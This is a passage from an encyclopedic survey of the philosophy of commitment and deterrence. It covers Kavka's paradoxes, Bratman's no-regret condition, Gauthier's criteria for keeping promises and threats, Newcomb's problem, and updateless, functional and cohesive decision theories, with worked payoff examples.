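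In a footnote, Lewis considers a possible argument for Gauthier's side. To give itself the intention to retaliate, the defender would have to acquire a desire that motivated it to do so, and retaliating would satisfy that desire. Anyone who succeeded in forming the intention would therefore seem to have made it rational to carry out. Lewis replies that the new desire might not fit with the agent's other desires. Retaliating would then be rational only in the minimal sense that it satisfied one desire, since it would not serve the agent's desires as a whole.

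This reply helps explain how a defender could retaliate even though its payoffs favoured holding fire, since it would have a motive that conflicts with its overall aims. Whether such a defender is irrational depends partly on how demanding the standard of rationality is. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, reports that for Lewis the defender would clearly be less than fully rational only by a very high, and perhaps inappropriate, standard.

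### Looking back from the end of the plan

Michael Bratman keeps the linking principle and looks for a better account of when following through is rational. His *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009) starts from the fact that people settle partial plans in advance and fill them in over time. Plans help them organise their own activities and coordinate with others. An agent that dropped a plan whenever its preferences shifted would lose much of this benefit. But an agent that never reconsidered would be, in the words of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, like "a machine that is locked into the plan".

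Bratman adds a no-regret condition, which the same notes divide into two parts. If the agent sticks to its plan, it will be glad at the plan's end that it did. If it abandons the plan, it will regret this at the plan's end.

Metapsychology's *Faces of Intention*, a review of Bratman's essays, describes a pianist who knows that drinking wine at dinner will spoil that night's concert. Before dinner, the pianist wants to play well and plans not to drink, but at the table the wine becomes more attractive. After the concert, the pianist will be glad to have refused the wine or will regret having drunk it. Both parts of the condition hold, so refusing the wine can be rational even for someone who would now prefer to drink it.

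Drinking the toxin fails both parts of the condition. If the recipient wins the money and then drinks, she suffers a day's illness for nothing and ends with 90 when she could have had 100. If she does not drink, she has no cause for regret. She may be glad that she intended to drink, because the intention made her rich, but the condition concerns whether she would be glad to have followed through. Drinking is therefore not rational on Bratman's account. The linking principle then implies that forming the intention is not rational either, so he rejects Formation.

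The condition gives the defender in the retaliation example no reason to retaliate. If it retaliates, it will know that it could have done better by holding fire, which would have left it nothing to regret except the failure of its threat. Even the borrower fails the test, since repaying leaves it worse off. The person who planned to wait a day for 15 instead of taking 10 has a much better case for sticking to his plan, because on the second day he will be glad he waited and would have regretted giving in.

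Whether an agent regrets a choice can depend on when he looks back on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Massimo, who must choose between a longer massage early on and a shorter one later, and who cares more about future pleasures than past ones. If he takes the longer massage, he will regret it afterward, during the time when he could still have been looking forward to the shorter one. If he waits for the shorter one, he may regret waiting once both dates have passed. Bratman's condition therefore needs a reason for giving special authority to the agent's view at the end of the plan.

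Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, notes that Bratman first stressed the practical need for stable intentions and later based the no-regret condition on a broader theory of when an attitude has authority to speak for the agent. Hinchman instead bases the stability of intentions on self-trust. His earlier paper *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and proposes refocusing the no-regret condition on whether an agent can trust its own earlier commitment. Rudy-Hiller doubts the linking principle itself, because Ted rationally forms his intention even though it may not be rational for him to act on it.

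### The morality of carrying out a threat

Whether retaliation serves the defender's aims is a different question from whether it is morally permissible. A defender that doesn't care about foreign civilians might lose nothing by killing them, but killing them would still be wrong. Lewis points out that the two questions have the same answer when the agent's aims are morally good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them ineffectively.

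The moral counterpart of Linking is Kavka's Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious in ordinary cases. A man who is about to commit murder when his victim dies of a heart attack is as bad as a murderer. Someone who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is not excused even if the neighbour stays polite. Critics of nuclear deterrence such as Anthony Kenny used the principle to condemn the threat even if nobody ever carried it out.

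Kavka exempts deterrent intentions from the principle because they can do good without being carried out. The deterrer accepts some risk of later killing deliberately, but Kavka distinguishes accepting that risk from killing. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan also rejects the argument from wrongful intentions, although he believes there are other strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence.

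Even if making the threat is right, the people who are prepared to carry it out may be irrational or morally flawed. Kavka thinks they must be. Kroon argues that fully rational and moral agents can form and keep the intention to retaliate, while knowing that retaliating would be irrational and immoral. Lewis sees no need for a single verdict on the whole person, and is willing to call the same person good for protecting his country and evil for being ready to massacre people who had no say in the attack.

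In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein (1999) asks whether a legitimate threat can make it permissible to inflict harm that would otherwise be wrong. Under the old common-law rule, police could shoot a suspected felon who ignored a warning to stop, even though killing someone merely to prevent his escape seems excessive. One could justify the rule by its effect on future suspects. Finkelstein objects that this justification would use the person shot as an example to others, without justifying the violence against him in particular.

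Larry Alexander and Warren Quinn offered a different defence, which Finkelstein also discusses. They argued that if it is legitimate to threaten harm to deter a wrong, it is legitimate to build a machine that inflicts the harm automatically when the threat fails, and that if using the machine is legitimate, so is inflicting the harm in person. Without further limits, this argument permits far too much. As Alexander acknowledged, it would allow a town to protect a courthouse lawn with an automatic machine gun, provided it gave trespassers adequate notice.

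Finkelstein objects mainly to the step from the machine to the person. Someone who sets up a machine decides once, while the threat can still deter, but someone who carries out the threat by hand has to decide again after it has failed, and this later decision is the one that needs justifying. The same objection applies to the rationality of retaliation. Even if a retaliating machine is worth buying, retaliation may not be the better choice for a defender without one who is already under attack.

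Lewis doubted that actual nuclear deterrence raised the paradox. After a large attack, a commander would not know how much of the country had survived, what weapons the enemy still had, or whether a counterattack might stop the war, so he could never be certain that a counterattack would achieve nothing but revenge. Lewis thought that intending to counterattack only if, and only as far as, it was right would be frightening enough to deter, so nobody would have to intend useless slaughter. Kroon, however, thinks that real deterrers did adopt the policy of massive retaliation, though perhaps inconsistently, or only as a last resort within a more flexible strategy.

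## Judging dispositions instead of acts

Gauthier agreed with Kavka that a rational agent can intend to do something only if it expects that doing it will be rational. But he also wanted rational agents to be able to make sincere promises and, in his earlier work, sincere threats. He therefore evaluated dispositions, or ways of deliberating, before acts. He judged a disposition by its total effects, including what other people do because they detect it. An act then counts as rational if the best way of deliberating selects it, even if another act would have better consequences at the time.

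### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier developed this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting then brings 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other person does. A straightforward maximiser, who always picks the act with the highest expected utility, therefore defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates when they expect the other person to cooperate, and otherwise defects.

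MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* describes the version that interested Gauthier, in which people first choose a disposition and make it their own. They then meet, try to read each other's dispositions and may promise to cooperate. Finally they separate, and each makes a choice that the other can no longer observe or influence. A person's disposition can therefore affect what the other does, but their final act can't.

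Whether an agent does better as a constrained maximiser depends on how well others can read its disposition. Suppose an agent meets a constrained maximiser who can tell, with probability a, whether the agent is going to cooperate. An agent disposed to cooperate expects a payoff of 3a, because its partner cooperates with probability a and otherwise leaves it with nothing. An agent disposed to defect expects a × 1 + (1 − a) × 4, or 4 − 3a. The disposition to cooperate is better if a is above two thirds. Below that, the defector fools its partner often enough to do better.

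Gauthier, quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), counts a disposition as rational if and only if someone who holds it can expect his choices to yield at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition. When dispositions are easy enough to read, constrained maximisation passes this test and straightforward maximisation fails it.

An objector can accept all this and still say, as Parfit did, that it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate but irrational to act on it. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, traces the appeal of this objection to an analogy with belief. A useful belief can still be false, because truth is a separate standard from usefulness. The objector assumes that acts also have a separate standard, which is whether an act is the best one available at the time. Gauthier sees no reason to accept this. A way of deliberating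 determines some acts and makes others possible, such as giving a sincere promise, and both effects bear on how well the agent's life goes. He concedes that the objector's view is consistent. But it implies that agents who deliberate rationally and correctly sometimes defeat their own aims, and he thinks it a mistake to accept such an account if another one avoids this result.

### Two criteria for following through

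In a 1984 paper on deterrence, Gauthier argued that if forming an intention maximised expected utility, acting on that intention is rational. By this criterion, the defender in the retaliation example should retaliate if the attack comes, because it did best by intending to retaliate (−11 is better than −50). An agent that follows the criterion can still drop a plan if its circumstances turn out quite different from those it envisaged, or if it discovers that it never had good reason to adopt the plan. But the defender did envisage an attack and gave it a probability of 0.1, so the attack doesn't justify dropping the plan.

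In 1994 Gauthier replaced this criterion with the rule that an agent should follow through on a commitment only if it expects doing so to leave it at least as well off as making no commitment would have. The rule doesn't require following through to be the best act now available or the commitment to be the best one the agent could have made. For example, a buyer offers $100 for an object and later realises that the seller would have taken $50. He should still pay, because he is better off than if he had made no offer. If he thought it rational to back out of every offer he came to regard as too high, sellers who knew this would not deal with him. But suppose someone promises to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting an interview that matters greatly to his future. Keeping the promise would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he should break it, at least if his absence would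 only slightly inconvenience his friend.

Gauthier calls an act intentionally compatible with the agent's earlier acts if the agent could have performed each of them while intending to perform this one. Breaking a promise, for example, is not compatible with having made it sincerely. When some of its options conflict with an earlier act in this way, the agent compares how well it expects its life to go if it picks the best compatible option with how well it expects its life would have gone if it had never restricted itself. If the first is at least as good, the agent chooses only among the compatible options. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and the agent does whatever is best now.

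Gauthier tests his account on two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each does better if they harvest together. The farmer whose crops ripen first promises to return his neighbour's help. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour, so once he has had the help, returning it would only leave him worse off. His neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. In a later version, Gauthier gives the first farmer a payoff of 5 if each harvests alone, 8 if they help each other and 10 if he receives help without returning it. With these figures, he should return the help under both criteria, because the promise was worth making and he ends with 8 when he would have had 5 without it.

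Gauthier imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One lives farther from the road and decides to stop contributing, because the other needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. The other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. Suppose shared upkeep is worth 10 to the farmer who makes the threat, maintaining the lane alone is worth 4 and having no usable lane is worth 0. If the threat has a 0.8 chance of working, its expected value is 8. But if it fails and he carries it out, he ends with 0 instead of the 4 he would have had without making it. Under the 1984 criterion, he should abandon the lane, while under the 1994 criterion, he should maintain it.

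A promise can also turn out badly. In the later version of the harvest story, if the first farmer returns the help, he has a 0.8 chance of ending with 8 and a 0.2 chance of being unlucky and ending with 0. An unconditional promise is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him, compared with 5 if he harvests alone. He might prefer to promise his help only if he is lucky, but then his neighbour would expect 0.8 × 10 = 8, less than the 9 the neighbour gets by working alone, so only an unconditional promise will persuade the neighbour to help. By the 1984 criterion, the farmer should make the promise and keep it even if he is unlucky. By the 1994 criterion, he should break it if he is unlucky. He knows this beforehand, so he can't sincerely make the promise and gets only 5.

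| Commitment | Value when made | Result of following through | Expected without it | 1984 criterion | 1994 criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest promise | 8 | 8 | 5 | Help | Help |
| Lane threat, after it fails | 8 | 0 | 4 | Abandon the lane | Maintain the lane |
| Risky promise, after bad luck | 6.4 | 0 | 5 | Help | Don't help |
| Retaliation example, after an attack | −11 | −110 | −50 | Retaliate | Hold fire |

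An ordinary threat always fails the 1994 test once the other party has ignored it, because the threatener has committed itself to something worse for it than giving in. This is true even if the defender concludes that this rival would have attacked anyway, since retaliating then yields −110 and giving in yields −100.

Gauthier explains his change of mind by what the agent learns. Someone who makes a threat believes it is her best course, and when it fails she learns that it has not made her life go better. Someone who receives help in return for a promise doesn't learn this, because the promise got her what she wanted. The defender could answer that it never thought the threat was certain to work. It allowed for a one-in-ten chance of an attack, and one attack doesn't show that this estimate was wrong. It has learned that it was unlucky, and it is not obvious why bad luck should cancel a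 commitment it made knowing the risk.

### Threats as part of a policy

Gauthier argued that some sincere threats can be rational as part of a larger commitment, although the 1994 criterion seems to make all of them irrational. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating may lose money on a particular occasion, even counting the effect on the firm's reputation, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Because the policy required the firm to make the threat as well as carry it out, the firm should compare its position with having no policy at all.

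Suppose the defender faces twenty rivals in turn, each with the probabilities and payoffs of the retaliation example, and none of them learns what happened to the others. Without threats, the defender expects 20 × (−50) = −1,000. If it threatens every rival and retaliates against every attack, it expects 20 × (−11) = −220. If the first rival attacks and the defender retaliates and keeps to its policy, it can expect −110 + 19 × (−11) = −319, far better than −1,000. So it should retaliate, although a defender with only one rival should not. By the same calculation, the defender should retaliate if it faces three rivals (−132 compared with −150) but not if it faces two (−121 compared with −100).

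Over all twenty rounds, the policy comes out ahead if there are nine or fewer attacks. The chance of ten or more is about seven in a million. After a tenth attack, retaliating would bring the total to −1,100, so the policy would no longer justify retaliating.

Reputation gives a weak monopolist in the chain-store game no reason to fight in the last town, because no later entrants will see the fight. By Gauthier's criterion, however, the defender should retaliate even against the twentieth and last rival, because it compares its whole record with how it would have done without the policy. Two defenders might therefore suffer the same attack and face the same choice between −100 and −110, but only the one with nineteen earlier rivals would have a reason to retaliate. It is hard to see why its earlier successes should matter, since it keeps the benefit from them whatever it does now. Gauthier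 can reply that an exception for the last rival is incompatible with the policy the defender sincerely adopted. But a single threat also rules out an exception, and he lets the defender make one in that case.

Even a profitable policy can't include what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the agent that carried them out. Suppose the defender could threaten one of the twenty rivals with a response that would leave the defender at −5,000, and that the threat would cut the chance of an attack to 0.001. The threat has an expected value of −5, better than the −11 of an ordinary one. But if it failed, the defender would lose more by carrying it out than the whole policy could save. By the 1994 criterion the defender wouldn't carry it out, so it can't sincerely make the threat.

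Gauthier admits that this limit may keep a rational agent from avoiding serious misfortune. He doesn't think returning to the 1984 criterion would help, because an agent that carried out an apocalyptic threat would knowingly bring on disaster. In his view, no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent's life goes best as judged from every point in it. He also suspects that threats make sense only among people who are less than fully rational, since it may be rational to have a policy of resisting threats.

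### MacIntosh's objections

MacIntosh argues that neither of Gauthier's criteria gives an agent a reason to follow through, a difficulty he calls the reversion problem. A disposition to retaliate may be the best one to have before the rival decides, but after the attack it can do no more good, and a disposition to hold fire becomes the best one to adopt. An agent that judges its dispositions by their effects should then switch. The same goes for the farmer after his neighbour has helped him. If others foresee the switch, the original disposition won't influence them, and Gauthier's theories recommend the same acts as straightforward maximisation.

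In correspondence with MacIntosh, Gauthier suggested that an agent whose commitments reverted in this way would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know its commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks that Gauthier hasn't described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem. The agent keeps the same desires and keeps judging its intentions by them, so its judgment changes with its situation.

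MacIntosh also doubts that Gauthier had good reason to treat threats and promises differently. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help gives up 2, and the defender who retaliates gives up 10. Both pass over a better option and differ only in degree, though the farmer is at least better off than if he had made no promise. MacIntosh suggests that an agent following the 1994 criterion chooses intentions to limit the worst that could happen, whereas one following the 1984 criterion maximises expected utility. In the retaliation example, limiting the worst outcome means accepting an expected utility of −50 instead of −11 to avoid a possible −110, when the worst outcome without a threat is already −100.

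His most ambitious charge is that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. Suppose the defender could have itself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. The theory seems to require this, because refusing would make the defender's life go worse. But it also seems to forbid it, because the brainwashing would produce an intention that the theory rules out. Parfit or Lewis could avoid the contradiction by judging the brainwashing and the intention separately, but this would be awkward for Gauthier. He rejected the standard theory partly because it gives rational agents reason to look for ways to become irrational, and his own theory now gives a defender with a single rival the same reason.

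MacIntosh proposes that the agent should change its desires instead. Before making the threat, the defender comes to want peace above all, but if it is attacked anyway, it wants to retaliate more than it wants to avoid further harm. Retaliating will then serve its new desires, and it will have no reason to switch back after the attack, because by those desires switching back would be a loss. MacIntosh thinks that a fully rational agent would need no drug or hypnotist to do this. Its desires would change by themselves whenever the change served them, much as its beliefs change in response to evidence.

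The comparison with evidence is doubtful. Evidence for a belief bears on whether the belief is true, but the usefulness of wanting revenge doesn't show that revenge is worth having. MacIntosh can reply that, on a Humean view, which he thinks Gauthier shares, nothing about a desire's object makes the desire rational or irrational, so usefulness is the only standard left. But his proposal changes the problem more than it solves it because, like the drug that makes the defender vengeful, it replaces the payoffs in the retaliation example.

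### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to a puzzle that separates the value of a disposition from the value of an act without involving a promise or threat. An agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take both or only the opaque one. The day before, a predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nozick asked readers to imagine having enormous confidence in the predictor. The chapter *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) specifies that the predictor has been right 90% of the time.

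Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how likely each outcome is given that the agent performs it. If the agent takes only the opaque box, there is a 90% chance that the predictor foresaw this and put the million in it, so the act has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If the agent takes both boxes, the chance of getting the million is only 10%, and the expected value is $100,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. The theory therefore recommends taking only the opaque box.

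Causal decision theory judges an act only by what it can bring about, and gives it no credit for being a sign of a good outcome. The million is already in the box or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Let q be the agent's probability that it is there. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, but it doesn't cause the second to land heads.

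The distinction seems to favour causal decision theory in medical cases. Greene discusses a case in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a certain condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking would gain nothing by abstaining, because her choice has no effect on whether she has the condition. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that she should abstain anyway, though some of its defenders deny this.

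In a variant with two transparent boxes, the agent can see whether the million is there before choosing. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take the extra $1,000, since they can already see what the boxes contain. But a predictor who can foresee this will leave the second box empty, so both tend to end up poor, as Greene points out. This variant is closer to the retaliation example. Once the attack has happened, both theories favor not retaliating, because the defender knows about the attack and retaliating would neither cause peace nor be evidence of it.

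### Fisher's critical point

Anyone who judges dispositions instead of acts must also choose when to judge them. In Newcomb's problem, the best disposition before the prediction is to take one box, but afterwards it is to take both. Greene notes that Gauthier's earlier theory does not specify this time. McClennen's resolute chooser judges a plan from the time of resolving to follow it, but someone who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are on the table has made no resolution and would take both.

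Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* repairs Gauthier's theory by changing the time from which dispositions are judged. Fisher judges them from a critical point, defined as the last time before the choice that would have been a natural opportunity for the normal shaping of dispositions. In a brief episode such as Newcomb's problem, the critical point comes before the story begins, and so before the visit to the predictor. The agent should therefore take one box even if it never thought about the matter beforehand. In the retaliation example, if the critical point comes before the threat, the defender should retaliate. This also answers the reversion problem, because it no longer matters which disposition would be best after the attack.

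The theory needs a rule for locating the critical point, rather than a resolution that the agent actually made, and the point isn't always easy to locate. If several weeks pass between the attack and when the defender can respond, the defender's leaders have a natural opportunity to reshape their dispositions. If the critical point falls in those weeks, the best disposition is to hold fire, so the defender would have to retaliate if it could do so at once but not if it had to wait.

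A different difficulty arises if the predictor worked from a snapshot of the universe taken before the agent was born, because nothing that shaped the agent's dispositions during its life could have affected the prediction. One could move the critical point back and consider how the forces that produced the agent might have given it other dispositions. Greene thinks this would test whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's way of making decisions.

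Fisher doesn't think intuitions about particular cases strongly favor either his theory or causal decision theory. He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality. If one of those purposes is to teach people how to choose, the argument has some force, because teaching shapes dispositions before anyone knows which situations will arise. Someone who has already been attacked and wants advice may need a different notion of rationality.

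### The argument from success

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Decision theorists phrase the resulting question as "why ain'cha rich?" Gauthier uses the same reasoning to defend promises. He thinks a theory is at fault if its followers do worse than others by their own standards despite making no mistakes.

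Greene gives this argument a more careful form by comparing decision theory to testing a drug. An experimenter varies one thing, the independent variable, holds the other relevant factors fixed and sees what happens. Taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more in a thought experiment that varies the act and leaves the contents of the boxes fixed. But if the experiment varies the theory an agent follows, starting before the prediction, agents whose theory tells them to take one box end up richer. Greene concludes that causal decision theorists and their critics are testing different things and don't have to disagree about what causes what.

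Greene argues that the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reason. This is his reply to the objection that the predictor simply rewards irrationality, so the riches prove nothing. He excludes cases in which the reward depends on which theory an agent believes. If a demon killed everyone who believed in causal decision theory, that would not show that the theory is bad, just as poisoning the patients who received a flu treatment would not show that the treatment is bad. Greene also assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, so that he doesn't blame a theory for their other failings.

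By this standard, Gauthier's 1994 criterion does well in cases like the harvest promise but badly in cases that involve threats, as Greene observes. The 1984 criterion does better in threat cases, since it gets the defender −11 instead of −50.

One can also object that agents who hold the standard theory do as well as they can, given that they are rational. On this view, a farmer who can't sincerely promise to return help is unlucky, much like one who is too weak to work. Gauthier rejects the comparison because rationality, unlike weakness, doesn't limit what a person can do. A rational person chooses among the acts possible for her according to her reasons. The farmer could help his neighbour if he thought he had sufficient reason to, so if only his theory of rationality stops him, he should ask whether the theory is right.

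The critics' main reply relies on Parfit's distinction between having a useful disposition and acting on it. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* illustrates it with a variation on one of Parfit's stories. Tom is visibly disposed to carry out his threats at any cost. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, and Joe obeys. Afterwards Joe takes a pill that makes him just as visibly disposed to ignore threats, and Tom leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and repeats the threat. Joe ignores it, and both men die. Taking the pill was a good idea, but ignoring that last threat looks disastrously foolish.

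Chappell is partly replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that a rational agent should never envy someone else's mere choices. Yudkowsky thinks that a person who took both boxes and got $1,000 must wish she had chosen as the millionaire did. Chappell says the two-boxer instead envies the millionaire's disposition. On Chappell's view, she would ideally have had that disposition when the predictor looked, and then surprised everyone by taking both boxes. One commenter on the essay answers that she couldn't have done this, because a predictor that could read her completely would have foreseen the surprise. This is a good answer if the predictor is perfect, but the defender's rival is not, since it attacks one time in ten even when the threat is sincere.

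Greene's comparison of theories supports retaliation only if we should evaluate the theory, followed from a time before the rival decides, because the average then includes the nine times in ten when no attack comes. If we should evaluate the act instead, the only results left to compare are −100 and −110, which favors holding fire. Greene justifies evaluating the theory by saying that it is odd to treat an agent's rationality as a hindrance once differences in ability, belief and luck have been removed. But a defender that has to retaliate has already had bad luck, and the critic is asking what it should do then.

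Another of Chappell's readers replies that Joe chose the wrong disposition, and proposes a disposition to ignore all threats except those that obviously come from an accidental glitch. That exception wouldn't encourage Tom to make threats on purpose, and it would have saved Joe's life. The defender can't improve its disposition in the same way, because an exception for attacks would leave no threat to deter the rival.

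## Choosing the whole policy from the earlier standpoint

Gauthier and Fisher judge an act by the disposition or way of deliberating behind it, so they have to say which dispositions the agent could have had, and when. Policy selection leaves the agent's psychology out of the comparison. The agent identifies the policy that was best from an earlier standpoint and does what that policy prescribes for its present situation. Many writers call this updateless choice, because the agent compares policies using its earlier probabilities, without updating them on what it has since learned.

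### How the rule works

The rule scores each policy by

EU(policy) = Σ P(world) × U(world, policy)

A world, in this formula, is everything the policy does not determine, such as how a coin lands or how a rival would respond to each policy. P(world) is its probability from the earlier standpoint, and U(world, policy) is the utility of what happens in that world if the agent has that policy. The agent finds the policy with the highest total, then does what that policy prescribes for the present observation. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the same two steps for an algorithm. The algorithm first scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, without using any input, and stores the best one. After that, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

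One way to get the figures in the retaliation example is to suppose that the rival is one of three kinds.

| Kind of rival | Probability | Threaten and retaliate | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in any case | 0.1 | −110 | −100 |
| Attacks unless the defender would retaliate | 0.4 | 0 | −100 |
| Never attacks | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are −11 and −50, as before. If the defender threatens and the rival attacks anyway, the defender knows it faces a rival of the first kind. An agent that updates on this considers only the first row, where holding fire is better by 10. An agent that selects a whole policy still weighs all three rows by their original probabilities, so it retaliates. It counts the rivals it would have deterred in favour of retaliating, even though it now knows it isn't facing one.

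The agent still uses evidence, since a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent states the probability that the next ball is red and is scored on accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, for example 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, and an agent that updated would give the same answer. Dai notes that the agent can leave out any world that never produces its present observation and doesn't depend on its response. Such a world adds the same amount to the value of every option. Policy selection therefore departs from updating only where the assumptions behind the earlier proof fail, for instance when the response to an event affects the event's probability.

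The rule also differs from resolute choice, which gives no guidance to an agent that never adopted a plan. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, stresses that his version of policy selection requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. It specifies which act an agent should choose, as the standard theories do.

### The hitchhiker and the mugger

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put figures on a case of Parfit's. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city, provided she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. If she knows what she will do in the city, the two policies are worth

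- paying: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- not paying: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

Paying would still be the better policy if the driver were right only 51% of the time. But once the agent is in the city, she can save $1,000 by walking away. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend this because she already knows she is safe, whereas policy selection recommends paying.

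Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure. The driver rescues only people she expects to pay, and the predictor provides the million only for people it expects to leave the $1,000. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is because the threat of death is more vivid, or because people feel they owe something to a person who saved them, and they distrust intuitions that vary in this way. But if gratitude explains why people would pay the driver, their willingness to pay is weak evidence for policy selection.

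In counterfactual mugging, the agent owes no debt of gratitude. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

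In advance, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. The predictor doesn't have to be very reliable. Dai writes the case as a short program, which shows that whether paying is the better policy depends on how much a willingness to pay raises the chance that the predictor expects payment. Paying has an expected cost of 50, and a rise of one percentage point offsets it, since 0.5 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 50.

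Gauthier's 1994 criterion gives different answers for the hitchhiker and for an agent that had promised to pay the mugger. The hitchhiker should keep her word, because her policy saved her life and, even after paying $1,000, she is far better off than if she had made no agreement. The other agent should break its promise, because its policy will never benefit it and paying would leave it $100 worse off than if it had never promised. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of the causal and evidential theories refuse the mugger's request, though they would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Under policy selection, the agent should pay even if it first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

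### Excusing agents that cannot bind themselves

Philosophers came to this rule partly through a dispute about who is to blame when rational agents do badly. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, until he has offered them all. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10.

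Suppose Eve is sure that her choice about one piece won't influence her other choices. One more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each piece is worth taking whatever she does with the rest. She takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had 0 by refusing every piece, or almost 1 by stopping after ten. If Eve could bind herself, she would commit to stopping somewhere. Merely resolving to stop wouldn't help, because after taking the last piece she had planned to take, she would still have good reason to take the next.

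Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is perfectly rational and suffers only because she can't bind herself. They argue that a series of choices can't be irrational if each choice in it is rational, because people face decisions one at a time and a rule about the whole series would give them no motive to act. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37.

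The same excuse would apply to a sophisticated defender that accepts −50, or buys a retaliating machine, because it can't sincerely threaten. Meacham's Binding Principle is the general claim that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He then shows that the principle has some unexpected consequences.

Evidential decision theorists use the argument from success, which is that they leave Newcomb's problem richer than causal decision theorists do. Arntzenius, a causal decision theorist, answered with a case where the evidential agent does worse. The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An evidential agent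 always backs the Red Sox, since that pays more if she is going to win and costs less if she is going to lose. She expects to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the predictions, backs the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

But an evidential agent who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so the Binding Principle excuses her loss. The principle doesn't excuse a causal agent in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its prediction before she was born, because binding herself couldn't affect the prediction and she would take both boxes anyway. The principle, which causal decision theorists proposed, therefore strengthens one of the main arguments against their theory.

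The principle also helps causal decision theory in other cases. Meacham describes a traveller between Damascus and Aleppo who knows that Death is waiting in whichever city Death predicted he would choose. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. He goes back and forth in the desert for hours, although he would rather reach either city quickly. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would pick a city and go.

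Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, with more options. To say that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself is only to say that she would have been fine in some other situation. He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But other theories can avoid these results, and he constructs one that does. His cohesive decision theory scores a strategy, meaning a rule that selects an act for every decision problem the agent could face, by

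CoEU(strategy) = Σ ic(w : strategy) × iu(w)

In this formula, w is a way things might turn out, ic gives the agent's initial degrees of belief, and iu gives its initial utilities. The colon can stand for evidential or causal dependence. The agent performs the act that the best strategy selects, which is the act it would have bound itself to. Eve may now stop after finitely many pieces, and the defender can make a sincere threat without a machine.

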